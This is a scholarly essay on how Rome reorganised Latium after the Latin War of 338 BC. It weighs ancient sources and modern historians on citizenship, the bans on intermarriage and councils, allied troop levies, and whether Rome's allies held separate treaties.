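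If Livy is right about the law, Latins had some legal route to citizenship by 177 BC. But he does not say when Rome passed the law, and it had a condition attached, so it is weak evidence for an unconditional right in 338 BC.

Livy also reports that in 195 BC the people of Ferentinum claimed that Latins became Roman citizens by enrolling for a Roman colony. He calls this a "new right" and says the senate ruled that the men were not citizens. *Latins and the Roman Citizenship in Roman Colonies* argues that scholars have generally misunderstood the passage. The word "new" is a problem for the view that Latins had always been able to become Roman by moving. Defenders of that view could reply that the men had enrolled but not yet moved, so what was new was claiming citizenship before the move.

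Bradley writes in *Mobility and the Early Roman Republic* that historians have recognised since the 1970s, thanks to the work of Carmine Ampolo, how common migration was in early Rome and central Italy. Latins spoke the same language as the Romans and could already own Roman land, so they hardly needed a special right to settle there, and Dionysius's version of the Cassian treaty does not mention one. It seems more likely that a fourth-century landowner from Tibur could move to Rome and hope that the censors would eventually register him, but had no legal right to registration.

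### Was incorporation a reward or a penalty?

Livy presents Capua's new status as a reward for its aristocrats' refusal to join the Latins, and that of Fundi and Formiae as thanks for letting Roman armies through. Oakley thinks that incorporation was generally an aggressive act rather than a reward, and that the people incorporated saw it as retribution. Key to Umbria supports him by pointing out that Rome had first defeated nearly all the communities it is known to have incorporated with voting rights, from Veii and its neighbours in the 380s BC to Aricia and Pedum in 338.

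Tusculum is the clearest example among the Latins, because it had been Roman for forty years when the war began. Tan says its enfranchisement in 381 BC was "no act of good will". He cites Cornell's comparison that nobody would have called it benevolent if Germany had made the French German citizens in 1941. Tan adds to the comparison a German tax collector who comes every year to raise money for the Wehrmacht. In 377 BC the other Latins seized Tusculum because, according to Livy, it had accepted Roman citizenship. In 340 BC the Tusculans themselves joined the war against Rome. Having the vote did not make them safe. Less than twenty years after the settlement, a tribune asked the Roman people to execute the men of Tusculum and enslave their wives and children, though the proposal failed.

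The best evidence for Oakley's view is Livy's account, in his ninth book, of how Rome dealt with the Hernici after some of them rebelled in 306 BC. Aletrium, Verulae and Ferentinum had stayed loyal, and Rome let them keep their independence and their own laws because they preferred these to Roman citizenship. Anagnia had fought, so it had to take citizenship without the vote and lost its magistrates, except those who looked after religious rites.

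The argument that Roman citizenship was a reward is stronger for individuals. Capua's horsemen clearly benefited from becoming Roman, since they received an annual payment and probably the vote. Ambitious families elsewhere could also benefit. Lucius Fulvius, from Tusculum, became consul at Rome about sixty years after his city lost its independence.

Whole communities had less reason to welcome citizenship. Mommsen wrote that while Rome was only one Italian city among many, everyone saw new citizens as a gain for Rome, which often imposed citizenship as a punishment. A city that became Roman lost the power to make war, peace and alliances. The smallholders of Aricia also had to pay a new tax, though they could rarely spare the time to vote at Rome and would never stand for office there. For the community as a whole, citizenship was a penalty, though a milder one than having its walls demolished.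 Livy was writing after the Italian allies had fought a war in which many of them wanted citizenship, and he may have assumed that their ancestors valued it as highly. Devereaux takes a middle position, that the same status could punish hostile states and, in Campania, recognize close ties. But Capua lost the Falernian plain, so it is hard to see the status as recognition for anyone there except the horsemen.

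### Did distance decide who could vote?

If incorporation was normally a penalty, Rome still had to choose whether to include the vote. Key to Umbria extends its argument about Velitrae into a general rule that Rome made this choice on practical grounds of distance, giving the vote to towns within about 60 kilometres of Rome but not to those beyond 90. Veii, Tusculum, Pedum and Aricia were within 25 kilometres. Lanuvium and the territory of Capena were within 35, Antium was at about 50, and the Faliscans, north of Rome, were at about 60.

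This makes sense because Romans had to vote in person, and a man from Capua would have needed about a week to walk to the assembly. It also explains some cases better than language does, because the people of Veii were Etruscans and those of Antium were Volscians by then. It would fit Tan's theory that Rome preferred to make defeated people full citizens and devised other categories when it found that its usual ways of raising troops and taxes would not work everywhere. A tax that depended on personal dealings between collectors, taxpayers and soldiers would have been easier to run in Aricia than in Capua.

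But the rule fails for individuals, since distance did not stop the Romans from giving the vote to people they trusted or wanted to please. If Oakley is right about the horsemen, Rome gave the vote to 1,600 men in Capua, more than 170 kilometres away. The Roman settlers on the Falernian plain, nearly as far off, had their own voting tribe from 318 BC.

Distance does not explain the status of towns after 329 BC well either. Satricum was about 50 kilometres from Rome and Anagnia about 60, yet both received Roman citizenship without the vote after fighting against Rome. Even within the years that Key to Umbria considers, the places at 90 kilometres or more were all in Campania or on the road to it, so the pattern might reflect how Rome treated one region. Distance is a reasonable explanation for why Aricia's citizens could vote and Capua's commoners could not, but it was one consideration among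 several. It also cannot explain why Tibur and Praeneste, both under 40 kilometres away, did not become Roman.

### What Rome gained in soldiers

Before the war, the Latins supplied as many soldiers as Rome. According to Livy, Rome usually raised four legions, each with 5,000 foot soldiers and 300 cavalry, so each side supplied over 21,000 men. After 338 BC, the men of Aricia, Lanuvium, Nomentum and Pedum counted towards Rome's half, while Tibur, Praeneste and the colonies sent their contingents separately. Rome could decide when to fight without consulting the allies. In 295 BC, when Rome beat a coalition of Samnites and Gauls at Sentinum, the army of the Latins and other allies was larger than the Roman one.

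The consuls used a document called the *formula togatorum*, or "schedule of those who wear the toga", to divide the demand for troops among the allies. While the military tribunes were selecting the Roman recruits, the allies' representatives met the consuls on the Capitoline hill in Rome and learned how many men their cities had to send and where to send them. Devereaux stresses how little anyone knows about the document. It may have listed the number of men in each community who were liable to serve, or set a ratio or sliding scale. The complaint of 177 BC implies that the demands did not fall automatically when people moved away. No evidence shows that Rome already had such a schedule in 338 BC.

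The fullest figures for Italy's soldiers date from 225 BC, when a large Gallic army crossed the Alps and Rome ordered its allies to send in lists of their men of military age. Polybius, who gives the results in his *Histories* (2.24), wanted to show how great a power Hannibal attacked seven years later. He therefore had a reason to prefer large numbers, but Devereaux says modern historians have made only small adjustments to his figures. Polybius also says that the Italians were so afraid of the Gauls that they obeyed eagerly and thought of the war as their own, so the lists may be more complete than they would have been in an ordinary year.

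| Group | Foot | Horse | Total | Romans and Campanians per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romans and Campanians | 250,000 | 23,000 | 273,000 | – |
| Latins | 80,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 | 3.2 |
| Samnites | 70,000 | 7,000 | 77,000 | 3.5 |
| Iapygians and Messapians (Apulia and the heel of Italy) | 50,000 | 16,000 | 66,000 | 4.1 |
| Sabines and Etruscans | 50,000 | 4,000 | 54,000 | 5.1 |
| Lucanians | 30,000 | 3,000 | 33,000 | 8.3 |
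| Marsi, Marrucini, Frentani and Vestini | 20,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 11.4 |
| Umbrians and Sarsinates | not divided | not divided | 20,000 | 13.7 |
| Veneti and Cenomani | not divided | not divided | 20,000 | 13.7 |

The last column divides the Roman and Campanian total by that of each group. The comparison is rough because the figures for the Etruscans, the Umbrians and the two northern peoples cover troops in the field rather than everyone who could serve. Polybius separately counts about 52,000 Romans and 64,000 allies who were already in the consuls' armies, in reserve at Rome, or on duty in Sicily and Tarentum. The published English translation gives each consul four legions, which would raise these numbers, but Polybius's grand total of about 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry fits better if the consuls had four between them.

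With those men included, Romans and Campanians made up 42 per cent of a total of about 768,000, and the allies 58 per cent. The armies Rome sent out had a similar balance. From 195 to 169 BC, each legion of 4,500 citizens went to war with about 7,100 allies on average.

The Latins had once had as many men as Rome, but by 225 BC they had less than a third as many as the Romans and Campanians combined. The settlement of 338 BC contributed to this change by moving several Latin cities and the Campanians to the Roman side of the count, but it explains only part of it, because Rome had conquered most of Italy by 225 BC. No other allied people had as many men as the Latins. The Latins, Samnites, Apulians and Etruscans would all have had to act together to outnumber the Romans and Campanians on the lists.

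## How were the Latin cities kept from acting together?

Before 338 BC the Latin cities could together raise as many soldiers as Rome, though none could alone, so Rome was safer if they could not combine. Livy records the main measure. The senators barred "the rest of the Latin cities" from having lawful marriage (*conubia*), enforceable property rights and contracts (*commercia*), or common councils (*concilia*) with one another.

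By "the rest" Livy means the Latin cities that Rome had not absorbed, but it is unclear whether he includes Tibur and Praeneste, which he has just dealt with by name. Chiabà thinks he does not. In her view, these two could still intermarry, trade and hold councils with each other, and the bans on doing so fell mainly on the seven old colonies, such as Setia and Norba. Mommsen thought that Rome isolated all the Latins in this way. Chiabà's reading fits the order of Livy's sentences better. But it is hard to believe that Rome would have let the two strongest Latin cities, the only ones whose troops had reached Pedum in 338 BC, go on holding joint councils.

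### Councils, marriages and land

The ban on councils was the most direct obstacle to joint action. In Livy's account, the Latins had used their councils to agree on their answer to the senate and on their plan of defence for 338 BC. A council let each city find out what the others would do before it committed itself. Without one, the magistrates of Norba could still send a messenger to Setia. But the seven colonies would have needed talks between 21 pairs of cities to reach the understanding that a single meeting had once provided, and any of the seven could have reported the talks to Rome. They had also lost their usual meeting place, Ferentina, which was now on Roman territory if it was near Aricia, as Oakley thinks.

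Oakley, quoted in Key to Umbria, concludes that there would never again be a Latin League "able to foster resentment against Rome". Smaller leagues seem to have disappeared too. Mommsen found no later group like the eight peoples who had dedicated the grove to Diana near Aricia, and he doubted this was an accident.

The marriage ban worked through inheritance. Later Roman lawyers explain that if a couple lacked *conubium*, their children had no legal father and were not his automatic heirs. A smallholder with little to leave could ignore this, but if a leading family of Circeii married a daughter to a landowner in Setia, her sons might lose their father's estate to his brothers or cousins. Such families supplied the magistrates and commanders of the Latin cities, and they used marriages to make alliances across Latium. Relatives also passed on news. Before the war, Rome had learned of the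 Latins' plans from people with private ties to Romans, whom Chiabà identifies as the horsemen of Capua. After the ban, a magistrate of Setia was less likely to have a brother-in-law in the senate of Norba who could tell him what was happening there.

A request from 188 BC gives an idea of what it meant to lack the right to intermarry. The Campanians, who had lost their Roman citizenship for joining Hannibal, asked the senate to let them marry Roman women, to let those who already had Roman wives keep them, and to treat the children of these marriages as legitimate heirs. The senate agreed. Livy does not say whether it made a similar allowance in 338 BC for existing marriages between people from different Latin cities.

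The ban on *commercium* covered less than "free trade", the phrase in Canon Roberts's English translation of Livy, suggests. A farmer from Signia could presumably still sell his oil for cash in Norba. But if he bought a vineyard there, he had no secure title to it, and if he lent money to a Norban, he might not be able to recover it in court. In disputes with one another, the Latins could no longer rely on the quick judgments that the Cassian treaty had promised. The ban probably had a slower political effect than the ban on councils. A man with farms in two territories had a personal interest in the safety of both cities, and over time there would have been fewer such men. Livy does not say whether owners had to sell the land they already held in other cities.

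### Could the Latins still marry Romans?

In Mommsen's view, each Latin city kept certain rights with Rome but lost the same rights with its neighbours. In his example, a citizen of Sutrium, a colony north of Rome, could own land in Rome but not in Praeneste, and could have legitimate children with a Roman wife but not with a wife from Tibur. A rich Latin who wanted to buy land abroad or marry his daughter into another city's elite therefore had to do so in Rome. Chiabà, borrowing a phrase from the historian Domenico Musti, calls Rome the "geometric centre" of the resulting system of annexed and allied cities.

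Mommsen believed that Rome began to isolate cities in this way with the colonies it founded after about 384 BC, and extended the practice to the other Latins in 338. He acknowledged in a note that the restriction first appears in the evidence for 338 BC, so the earlier start is his inference.

Most historians agree with Mommsen that the Latins could still marry Romans and own Roman land. Saskia Roselaar disagrees. Livy's Latin reads *conubia commerciaque et concilia inter se ademerunt*, and the grammar allows *inter se*, "with one another", to apply either to all three nouns or only to the councils. Roselaar takes it to apply only to the councils, which would mean that the Latins lost their marriage and property rights (*conubium* and *commercium*) altogether, including those they had with Romans. No source says that they got these rights back. The legal historian Fernand De Visscher preferred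 the more usual reading, and suggested that Rome strengthened its control by letting Latins marry into Roman families but not into one another's.

Some of Roselaar's supporting evidence is weak. She points out that Livy counts the land of Fregellae, a Latin colony, as foreign soil in 169 BC, and that according to the jurist Gaius, a law she dates to shortly before 90 BC classed Latins as foreigners. But historians on both sides accept that the Latins were not Roman citizens, and Rome could grant a foreigner the right to marry a Roman (*conubium*). Her better argument is that the recorded grants of *conubium* concern particular people or groups, such as the Campanians in 188 BC. The senate could use the right to reward or punish allies only if some of them lacked it.

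Roselaar makes an exception for the Latin colonies. Many colonists came from Rome, and they would have needed marriage and property rights to inherit from the relatives they left behind. Cicero mentions twelve colonies whose people could inherit from Roman citizens, which implies that other Latins could not. Roselaar suspects that this privilege went back only to Sulla, dictator in the late 80s BC, but she thinks it likely that colonists had such rights earlier.

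This exception is a problem if Chiabà is right that "the rest of the Latin cities" were mainly old colonies. On Roselaar's reading, the people who lost their rights with Rome in 338 BC would then have been colonists like those she thinks Rome later favoured. Rome would have had to restore the old colonies' rights at some point, and no source mentions this. Mommsen's reading is simpler for 338 BC. But Roselaar is right to question whether every Latin could marry a Roman for the next 250 years, because there is little evidence for such a general right.

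### How strict were the bans, and how long did they last?

Rome had no officials in Setia or Norba to check who was marrying whom. Even in Rome it was hard to tell whether a marriage was valid. The censors asked each man whether he had a wife "to the best of his knowledge", and under the emperors the law had to help people who had married a foreigner by mistake. The ban on intermarriage probably mattered most after a death, when a relative could claim the estate by arguing that the marriage had been unlawful.

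A court in Setia would have heard such a case under Setia's own law. For the ban to work, Rome must have required each city to stop recognising marriages and purchases by citizens of the others, presumably in its treaty with that city. None of these treaties survives, so historians do not know what the cities promised or whether they complied.

No source records the end of the bans. Altay Coşkun thinks that the ban on marriage did not last long. Roselaar replies that there is no evidence Rome lifted it. The jurist Servius Sulpicius described a form of betrothal that the Latins used until they received Roman citizenship in 90 BC, and some historians have taken this as proof that Latins from different cities could marry. But Servius does not say that the couples came from different cities. The ban on marriage could therefore have lasted for a generation or for nearly 250 years.

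The ban on councils did not prevent all consultation in the long run. In 209 BC twelve Latin colonies, including five of the seven old colonies, told the consuls that they could not supply any more men or money. The twelve colonies must have had some way to learn one another's intentions, whether or not Rome still forbade formal meetings.

### Barriers that did not depend on a ban

The people of Aricia and Lanuvium were now Roman citizens, so joining a Latin war against Rome would have made them traitors. Rome therefore did not need to forbid the two towns to attend a Latin council. Their people could still marry one another and buy land in one another's territory, but they did so as Romans, under Roman law.

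The location of the absorbed cities also helped to separate the Latins. Chiabà describes these cities as a belt around the old Roman territory, from Lanuvium, and perhaps Lavinium, in the south to Nomentum in the north-east. The Latins had once held a solid block of land around the Alban Mount. Rome made the first large gap in it by annexing Tusculum in 381 BC, and the settlement broke up much of the rest. Tibur and Praeneste remained independent, but they now had Roman territory around them.

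Rome's confiscation of land from Tibur and Praeneste probably isolated the two cities further. According to Key to Umbria, Daniel Gargola tentatively places the voting district that Tibur later joined between Tibur and Rome, and the one that Praeneste later joined between Praeneste and Tibur. If the confiscated land was next to these districts, as Taylor inferred, troops marching from one city to the other may have had to cross Roman settlers' fields. Each city had also once led a small group of dependent towns, but Rome had taken eight from Praeneste in 380 BC and two from Tibur in the 350s.

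Colonies had been less reliable as barriers before the war, because they could join the League. The best example is Setia, which Rome founded in 382 BC on land taken from the Volsci. Chiabà thinks that many of the settlers were Latins. Setia joined the League, and about forty years later it supplied one of the two praetors who led the Latins against Rome.

Colonies founded after 338 BC had no league to join. Mommsen writes that the later Latin colonies also had no share in the Latin Festival and did not count as part of Latium. Chiabà sees Sutrium and Nepet, which Rome founded in the 380s, as early models for them. Both had Latin status but were north of Rome, cut off from the other Latin cities. Rome also put colonies of its own citizens on the coast, at Antium in 338 BC and Tarracina in 329 BC. Mommsen writes that the earlier inhabitants of both places lost much of their land to the colonists.

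Rome's control of foreign policy mattered even more. Before the war, the senate had accepted that the Latins could fight whomever they pleased. If Oakley is right that the treaties after 338 BC ruled out an independent foreign policy, Tibur could no longer lawfully make an alliance with Praeneste, whether or not the two could hold a council.

Rome could also change the terms more easily, because it no longer needed the consent of all the Latins and could revise its agreement with Norba without asking Setia. Mommsen thought that the League had an agreed limit on the troops it had to supply, as well as its share of the gains of war. Both rights ended with the League, and anything similar that Rome allowed afterwards was a favour it could withdraw.

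The cities also had different complaints. Tibur wanted its land back, the Antiates had lost their ships, and the leading families of Norba could no longer marry into Setia. Lanuvium had lost no land that Livy mentions, and its people had full citizenship, so it would have had little to gain and a good deal to lose by supporting a protest from Tibur about confiscated land. Filippo Càssola and Luigi Labruna concluded that the differences in legal position helped to keep the Latins divided, whether or not the senate had planned it.

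### The festival on the Alban Mount

Besides their local self-government, the Latins kept their yearly meeting for the Latin Festival. Mommsen describes the League after 338 BC as a mere association for holding this festival. Roman magistrates presided over the festival, and each city that took part received a share of the meat from the sacrifice.

Two incidents in Livy show that Rome controlled the Latin Festival. In 199 BC envoys from Ardea complained to the Roman senate that their city had not received its share of the sacrificial meat, and the Roman priests ordered a repeat of the festival. Ardea went to the senate because the Latins no longer had a council that could hear the complaint. In 176 BC a magistrate from Lanuvium left the Roman people out of a prayer that had to include them, and the Romans held the festival again.

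The delegates could talk to one another while they were there, but planning a revolt would have been risky because the consuls were present, and so were people from Lanuvium and other towns that were now Roman.

The festival continued even as some of the communities that attended it declined. In 54 BC Cicero remarked that Labicum, Gabii and Bovillae could hardly find anyone to take part. A first-century inscription from Pompeii connects Lavinium's treaty with rites concerning the origins of both the Roman people and the Latins. Rome had no reason to suppress a shared religion that linked the two peoples' origins.

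### The Hernici and the Macedonians

The Hernici, the third partner in the old alliance, took no part in the war of 340 BC. When some of them rebelled in 306 BC, Rome treated them much as it had treated the Latins. Livy says that Anagnia, their leading city, held a council of the Hernican peoples, and all except Aletrium, Verulae and Ferentinum declared war. After Rome won, it let these three cities keep their own laws and allowed them to intermarry with one another. Anagnia and the other rebels lost their councils and their marriage rights.

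In this case Rome used marriage to separate loyal cities from disloyal ones. It evidently did not mind if three friendly cities kept marriage ties with each other, as long as they had none with Anagnia. In 338 BC, by contrast, Livy mentions no exceptions for good behaviour among "the rest of the Latin cities".

Anagnia's loss of marriage rights is puzzling, because its people became Roman citizens without the vote, and Roman citizens could normally marry one another. De Visscher thought the Anagnians lost only the right to marry other Hernici. Roselaar thinks they also lost the right to marry Romans, since Rome meant their new status as a punishment. If she is right, citizenship without the vote did not always include marriage rights, which is another reason to doubt that it was a uniform status.

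Livy also says that the three loyal cities were for a considerable time the only Hernici with the right to intermarry. This implies that other Hernici received it later, so at least one such ban probably ended. He makes no similar remark about the Latins.

Rome used the same restrictions on a much larger scale in Macedonia, in northern Greece. It defeated the last Macedonian king, Perseus, in 168 BC, and the next year its commander, Lucius Aemilius Paullus, announced the peace terms. According to Livy, the Macedonians were to be free and to pay Rome half the tax they had paid their kings. Paullus divided the country into four regions, each with its own council and magistrates. Nobody could marry, or own land or buildings, outside his own region. The Macedonians complained that their country was like an animal torn into parts that needed one another.

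The reference to land and buildings supports the narrow interpretation of *commercium*, at least for 167 BC. The restrictions were looser than those in Latium in one respect, because cities in the same region could still hold councils, intermarry and own property in one another's territory. Rome also used few of its other methods. It did not make any of the regions Roman or plant colonies between them, and it gave all four similar terms, so none had a much better position to protect.

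The division of Macedonia did not last. In 149 BC Andriscus, who claimed to be a son of Perseus, won control of the whole country. Rome defeated him in 148 BC and then made Macedonia a province under a Roman governor. The comparison with Latium is rough, since the Macedonians had long shared a king and lived much further from Rome. Even so, it suggests that bans on intermarriage and on owning land across borders alone could not keep a people divided for long. In Latium, the absorption of some cities, the settlers and the separate treaties probably did more to keep the Latins from acting together.

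## Was it a planned system of separate treaties?

The usual short description of Rome's rule over Italy is divide and rule through separate treaties. It combines a claim about law, that every ally had its own treaty with Rome, with a claim about motive, that the Romans meant to keep the allies apart. Either could be true without the other, since the Romans might have made treaties with every ally simply to get soldiers, or deliberately kept the allies apart without making treaties.

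### Did every ally have a treaty?

The belief that all the allies had treaties goes back to Mommsen. In his history of Rome, he assumed that the non-Latin allies had treaties, and wrote that Rome revised most of these to the allies' disadvantage after the war with Hannibal. Only a few loyal cities, such as Neapolis (Naples), Nola, Rhegium and Heraclea, kept their old rights. His later work on Roman public law was more careful. In the main passage, which Zack (2014) quotes in *Forschungen über die rechtlichen Grundlagen der römischen Außenbeziehungen während der Republik*, he wrote that some dependent states had a sworn alliance with Rome, while others owed their self-government to an unsworn agreement or a one-sided Roman law. He thought their rights were the same in substance, except that Rome could revoke any that were not secured by an oath.

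Historians of Italy continued to assume that all the allies there had sworn treaties. In *Treaties, allies and the Roman conquest of Italy*, John Rich questions whether they all did, leaving aside the Latin colonies, which Rome had founded itself. He regards the question as more than technical because it affects how historians understand both the conquest and the structure of Roman power.

Ancient writers mention fewer treaties than the usual view would suggest. Most of the clearest cases from 354 BC onwards come from Livy, while Cicero mentions the treaties of Heraclea and Iguvium, and Polybius those of Tibur and Praeneste.

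| Partner | Date (BC) | What ancient writers report |
|---|---|---|
| Samnites | 354; renewed in 341 and 304 | Asked for friendship and received an alliance |
| Lavinium | Renewed in 340 | Renewed every year afterwards |
| Tibur and Praeneste | Unknown | Roman exiles were safe there |
| Lucanians and Apulians | 326 | Promised weapons and men against the Samnites |
| Neapolis | 326 | Came over to Rome during a siege; later owed ships |
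| Teanum in Apulia | 317 | Asked for a treaty and got one on unequal terms, under Roman authority |
| Marsi, Paeligni, Marrucini and Frentani | 304 | Asked for peace and friendship |
| Vestini | 302 | Asked for friendship |
| Picentes | 299 | Soon afterwards reported a Samnite attempt to win them over |
| Heraclea | 278 | Made during the war with Pyrrhus; unusually favourable |
| Camerinum in Umbria | Before 205 | An equal treaty |
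| Iguvium in Umbria | Unknown | Cicero mentions it in a legal speech |

A few more names could go on the list. In a speech set in 193 BC, Livy has a minister of King Antiochus mention ships that Rome demanded under treaty from Rhegium and Tarentum as well as Neapolis. But there is little or no direct evidence of a treaty with the Messapians in the heel of Italy, or with most of the towns of Umbria and Etruria, so if every ally had one, most of the treaties have left no trace.

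The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livy's books on the years from 292 to 219 BC do not survive. Rome completed its conquest of Italy in those years and would have made many of its treaties then. If Livy's ninth and tenth books had been lost instead, we would know much less about Rome's treaties in the central Apennines.

Roman documents give conflicting evidence. An agrarian law of 111 BC identifies the Italian allies as those from whom Rome regularly demanded soldiers under the *formula togatorum*, and does not mention treaties. This supports Rich's view, since it suggests that supplying troops was what made a community an ally. But a law of 89 BC offered citizenship to people enrolled in "federate" states, using the adjective *foederatus*, which comes from *foedus*. The word's earliest surviving use is in a senate decree of 186 BC restricting the worship of Bacchus among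 the *foederati*. If the word meant "those with a treaty", the senate apparently thought of its allies as treaty partners.

Zack argues that "federate" meant more than having a treaty with Rome. Athens had one, but the elder Pliny, who listed the legal standing of cities across the empire in the first century AD, called it "free" and not "federate". Cicero called Aricia federate, although its people had been Roman citizens since the settlement. Zack concludes that the term described the personal standing of a community's citizens at Rome, where people from federate states enjoyed privileges that other foreigners lacked. On his definition, a foreign community needed a treaty to be federate, but a treaty alone was not enough. The decree of 186 BC therefore remains some evidence for the traditional view, though it does not prove that every ally was federate.

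A treaty did not necessarily mean that the partner was independent. Donald Baronowski points out in *Roman Treaties with Communities of Citizens* (1988) that Rome also had treaties with Latins and with communities of full or partial citizens. A treaty could survive from an earlier period, as Lavinium's did.

### Surrender, truces and friendship

A community without a treaty could still have obligations to Rome, most importantly through surrender (*deditio*). Livy describes the procedure in a story about the town of Collatia under the kings. The Roman king asks the town's envoys whether their people are free to decide for themselves, and then whether they surrender themselves, their city, fields, water, boundary stones, shrines and tools, and everything else that belongs to gods or men. They say yes, and he accepts. After that, the people of Collatia had no property or laws of their own except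 those the Romans chose to return.

A bronze tablet from Alcántara in western Spain records the terms given to a local people who surrendered to the Roman commander Lucius Caesius in 104 BC. He demanded the prisoners and horses they had taken, then declared them free and gave back the land, buildings and laws they had held the day before the surrender. They could keep these for as long as the Roman people and senate wished. The document contains no joint oath and no clause requiring both sides to agree to changes. The tablet shows that a people could govern itself under Rome without a treaty, though this evidence is distant in time and place from Umbria in 300 BC.

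The Romans also used looser ties. In 308 BC Ocriculum in Umbria became Rome's friend through a pledge. Friendship (*amicitia*) was an informal relationship of goodwill and mutual favours. In 294 BC three Etruscan cities, Volsinii, Perusia and Arretium, paid fines and received forty-year truces.

Informal friendship became Rome's normal tie outside Italy. Burton, in *Friendship and Empire*, counts only nine formal treaties in the Greek East, one with the Jews and three in Sicily between 353 and 146 BC, but hundreds of informal friendships. In just the first year of the first war with Carthage, either 52 or 67 Sicilian communities became Rome's friends. If the Romans had done the same in Italy, many of their allies there would have had no treaty.

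Devereaux, in *How to Roman Republic 101, Addenda*, leans toward thinking that the Italian allies had written treaties, though he considers the matter uncertain. He thinks so partly because Rome usually conducted diplomacy this way in better-documented periods, but Burton's figures count against that reason. Devereaux also relies on the Cassian treaty, whose text apparently survived long enough for later writers to read it. But Rome made that treaty with the Latins as a group, nearly two centuries before it dealt with the Marsi.

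Better evidence for treaties comes from the central Apennines. In 304 BC Rome crushed the Aequi within days, and the Marsi, Paeligni, Marrucini and Frentani sent envoys to ask for peace and friendship. Morelli (2024), in *Le relazioni diplomatiche fra i Romani e i popoli dell'Abruzzo antico*, thinks these peoples wanted a flexible friendship, since they had fought Rome only occasionally and hardly needed a peace. The senate instead gave them a *foedus*, which defined both sides' rights and duties more strictly. It had given the Samnites the same answer in 354 BC, and it gave the Vestini that answer in 302. In Italy, at least in these years, the Romans preferred sworn treaties even when the other side had asked for something looser.

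The Marsi kept their treaty even after some of them had rebelled. In 302 BC Rome was planting a colony of 4,000 men at Carseoli, which helped it control the road from Tibur into Marsian country. Some of the Marsi took up arms, and a Roman army captured three of their towns within a few days. Rome confiscated land from the Marsi but renewed the treaty. So a defeated people could still have a treaty rather than just a revocable grant.

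Even so, Livy seems to have associated a good treaty with people who had joined Rome willingly. He had two versions of how Neapolis changed sides, and thought the city's treaty made it more likely that it had returned to friendship of its own accord. While Rome was fighting the Samnites, it had good reasons to offer treaties, because it needed safe passage and friends behind the enemy. Those reasons were weaker after it beat Pyrrhus in 275 BC, when its opponents had nobody left in southern Italy to turn to. Practice probably varied, and Rich is probably right to reject a rule without exceptions, but we cannot tell from the evidence how many exceptions there were.

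The difference between a treaty and a decree could matter to an ally. Zack considers it ceremonial. He points out that a treaty was not permanent either, since the Romans could go to war once their priests had ruled that the other side had broken it. But an ally with a treaty could at least say that it had kept its oath and challenge the Romans to show otherwise. The people on the Alcántara tablet could not, because their terms lasted only as long as Rome wished.

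The form of each tie mattered less for joint action among the allies. Each community surrendered, promised friendship or swore a treaty for itself, and in every case it then had obligations to Rome and none to its neighbours. "Separate ties" is therefore a safer description than "separate treaties".

### Did personal ties raise the troops?

Some historians of the Roman army think that the debate about treaties focuses on the wrong thing, because social connections brought more Italian soldiers into Roman armies than formal agreements did. They point out that in Livy's account of the years before the wars with Carthage, peoples move in and out of cooperation with Rome with little regard for their treaties. Allied troops often seem eager to serve, and the sources seldom mention compulsion. These troops were led by powerful local men, who often had Roman friends. The peoples of Italy also shared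 many ideas about war and religion, which made it easier for them to fight together.

Their best example is Numerius Decimius, a Samnite nobleman who brought 8,500 of his countrymen to the Roman army in 217 BC. They argue that he raised these men through his social position, without holding public office, and that he was helping the dictator Fabius personally more than he was helping Rome. But Livy says that Decimius came on the dictator's orders and was the leading man in all Samnium by birth and wealth, so the story shows how an order from Rome and a great man's following could work together. They also cite the general Marius, who in 107 BC recruited Italians he already knew from earlier campaigns. These men supplemented his army, so they are weak evidence for how Rome raised the thousands of allies it needed every year.

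Morelli gives two earlier examples of Italians who fought for Rome with apparent enthusiasm. One is Caso Cantovios, known from a bronze plate found near a sanctuary of the Marsian goddess Angitia. Adriano La Regina reads the inscription as saying that Caso captured the object near the Gallic border and that his companions dedicated it to the goddess on behalf of the Marsian legions. La Regina connects it with the campaign that followed the battle of Sentinum in 295 BC. The inscription is in Latin, which would be a strange choice for an enemy of Rome. The plate has disappeared, and part of the word for "legions" is a restoration.

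The other is Oblacus, probably one of the Frentani, who led a cavalry squadron against Pyrrhus in 280 BC. He picked out the king, rode at him and died trying to kill him. Some historians think the episode is fiction. Morelli accepts it and takes Oblacus as a sign that at least some Italian nobles welcomed the opportunities Roman wars gave them.

Both men partly fit the argument about personal ties, but they belonged to peoples who had made treaties with Rome in 304 BC, and Morelli thinks Oblacus was in the Roman army because of that agreement. If the restoration is right, the "Marsian legions" were also raised by a whole people, not drawn from one nobleman's followers.

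Personal ties alone are unlikely to have produced armies in which more than half the men were allies, year after year. A Marsian noble might bring his tenants to help a Roman friend for one summer, but the Romans relied on allied troops whether or not their consuls had friends among the Marsi. Treaties and surrenders probably created the obligation to send soldiers. Local notables then decided who went and how willingly, and their friendships with Romans may have made the demand easier to accept.

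### Camillus and Machiavelli

Livy gives the fullest ancient account of what the Romans intended in 338 BC, in the speech the consul Camillus makes before the senate decides. Camillus says that the gods have let the senators decide whether Latium will continue to exist. The senators can secure lasting peace through cruelty or kindness. They could wipe out the Latins and make a desert of the country that has given them a splendid army of allies, or they could follow their ancestors and make Rome greater by granting the defeated citizenship. He adds that the firmest government by far is one that people are glad to obey, and leaves the choice to the senate.

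Camillus's speech, like the others in Livy, is poor evidence for what anyone thought in the fourth century BC, but it shows how an educated Roman of the first century BC explained the settlement. Camillus says nothing about dividing the Latins. He offers two options that would apply to all of them alike, but the senators insist, for practical reasons, on considering each city separately.

The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli used the speech in his *Discourses on Livy* (1510s), where he argues that the Romans avoided the middle way when judging their subjects (2.23). In his view, governing people means making sure that they either cannot harm you or have no reason to want to, by taking away their means of resistance or treating them so well that they would be foolish to want a change. Half-measures leave them angry and still able to act. He says the senate dealt with the important towns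 one by one, giving some citizenship and privileges and ruining the others by breaking up their cities, sending in colonists or moving the people to Rome.

He then turns to a rebellion by Arezzo against Florence in 1502. The Florentines exiled some of the citizens, fined others and took away their offices, but left the city standing. Machiavelli thought they should have destroyed it. His reading of Livy supports this argument but does not fit all the facts. Tibur had the strongest army in Latium, so it was certainly important. Rome took some of its land but left it independent, with its walls and magistrates, which is very like what Florence did to Arezzo. The "rest of the Latin cities", which lost their rights with one another but remained separate communities, also got something in between.

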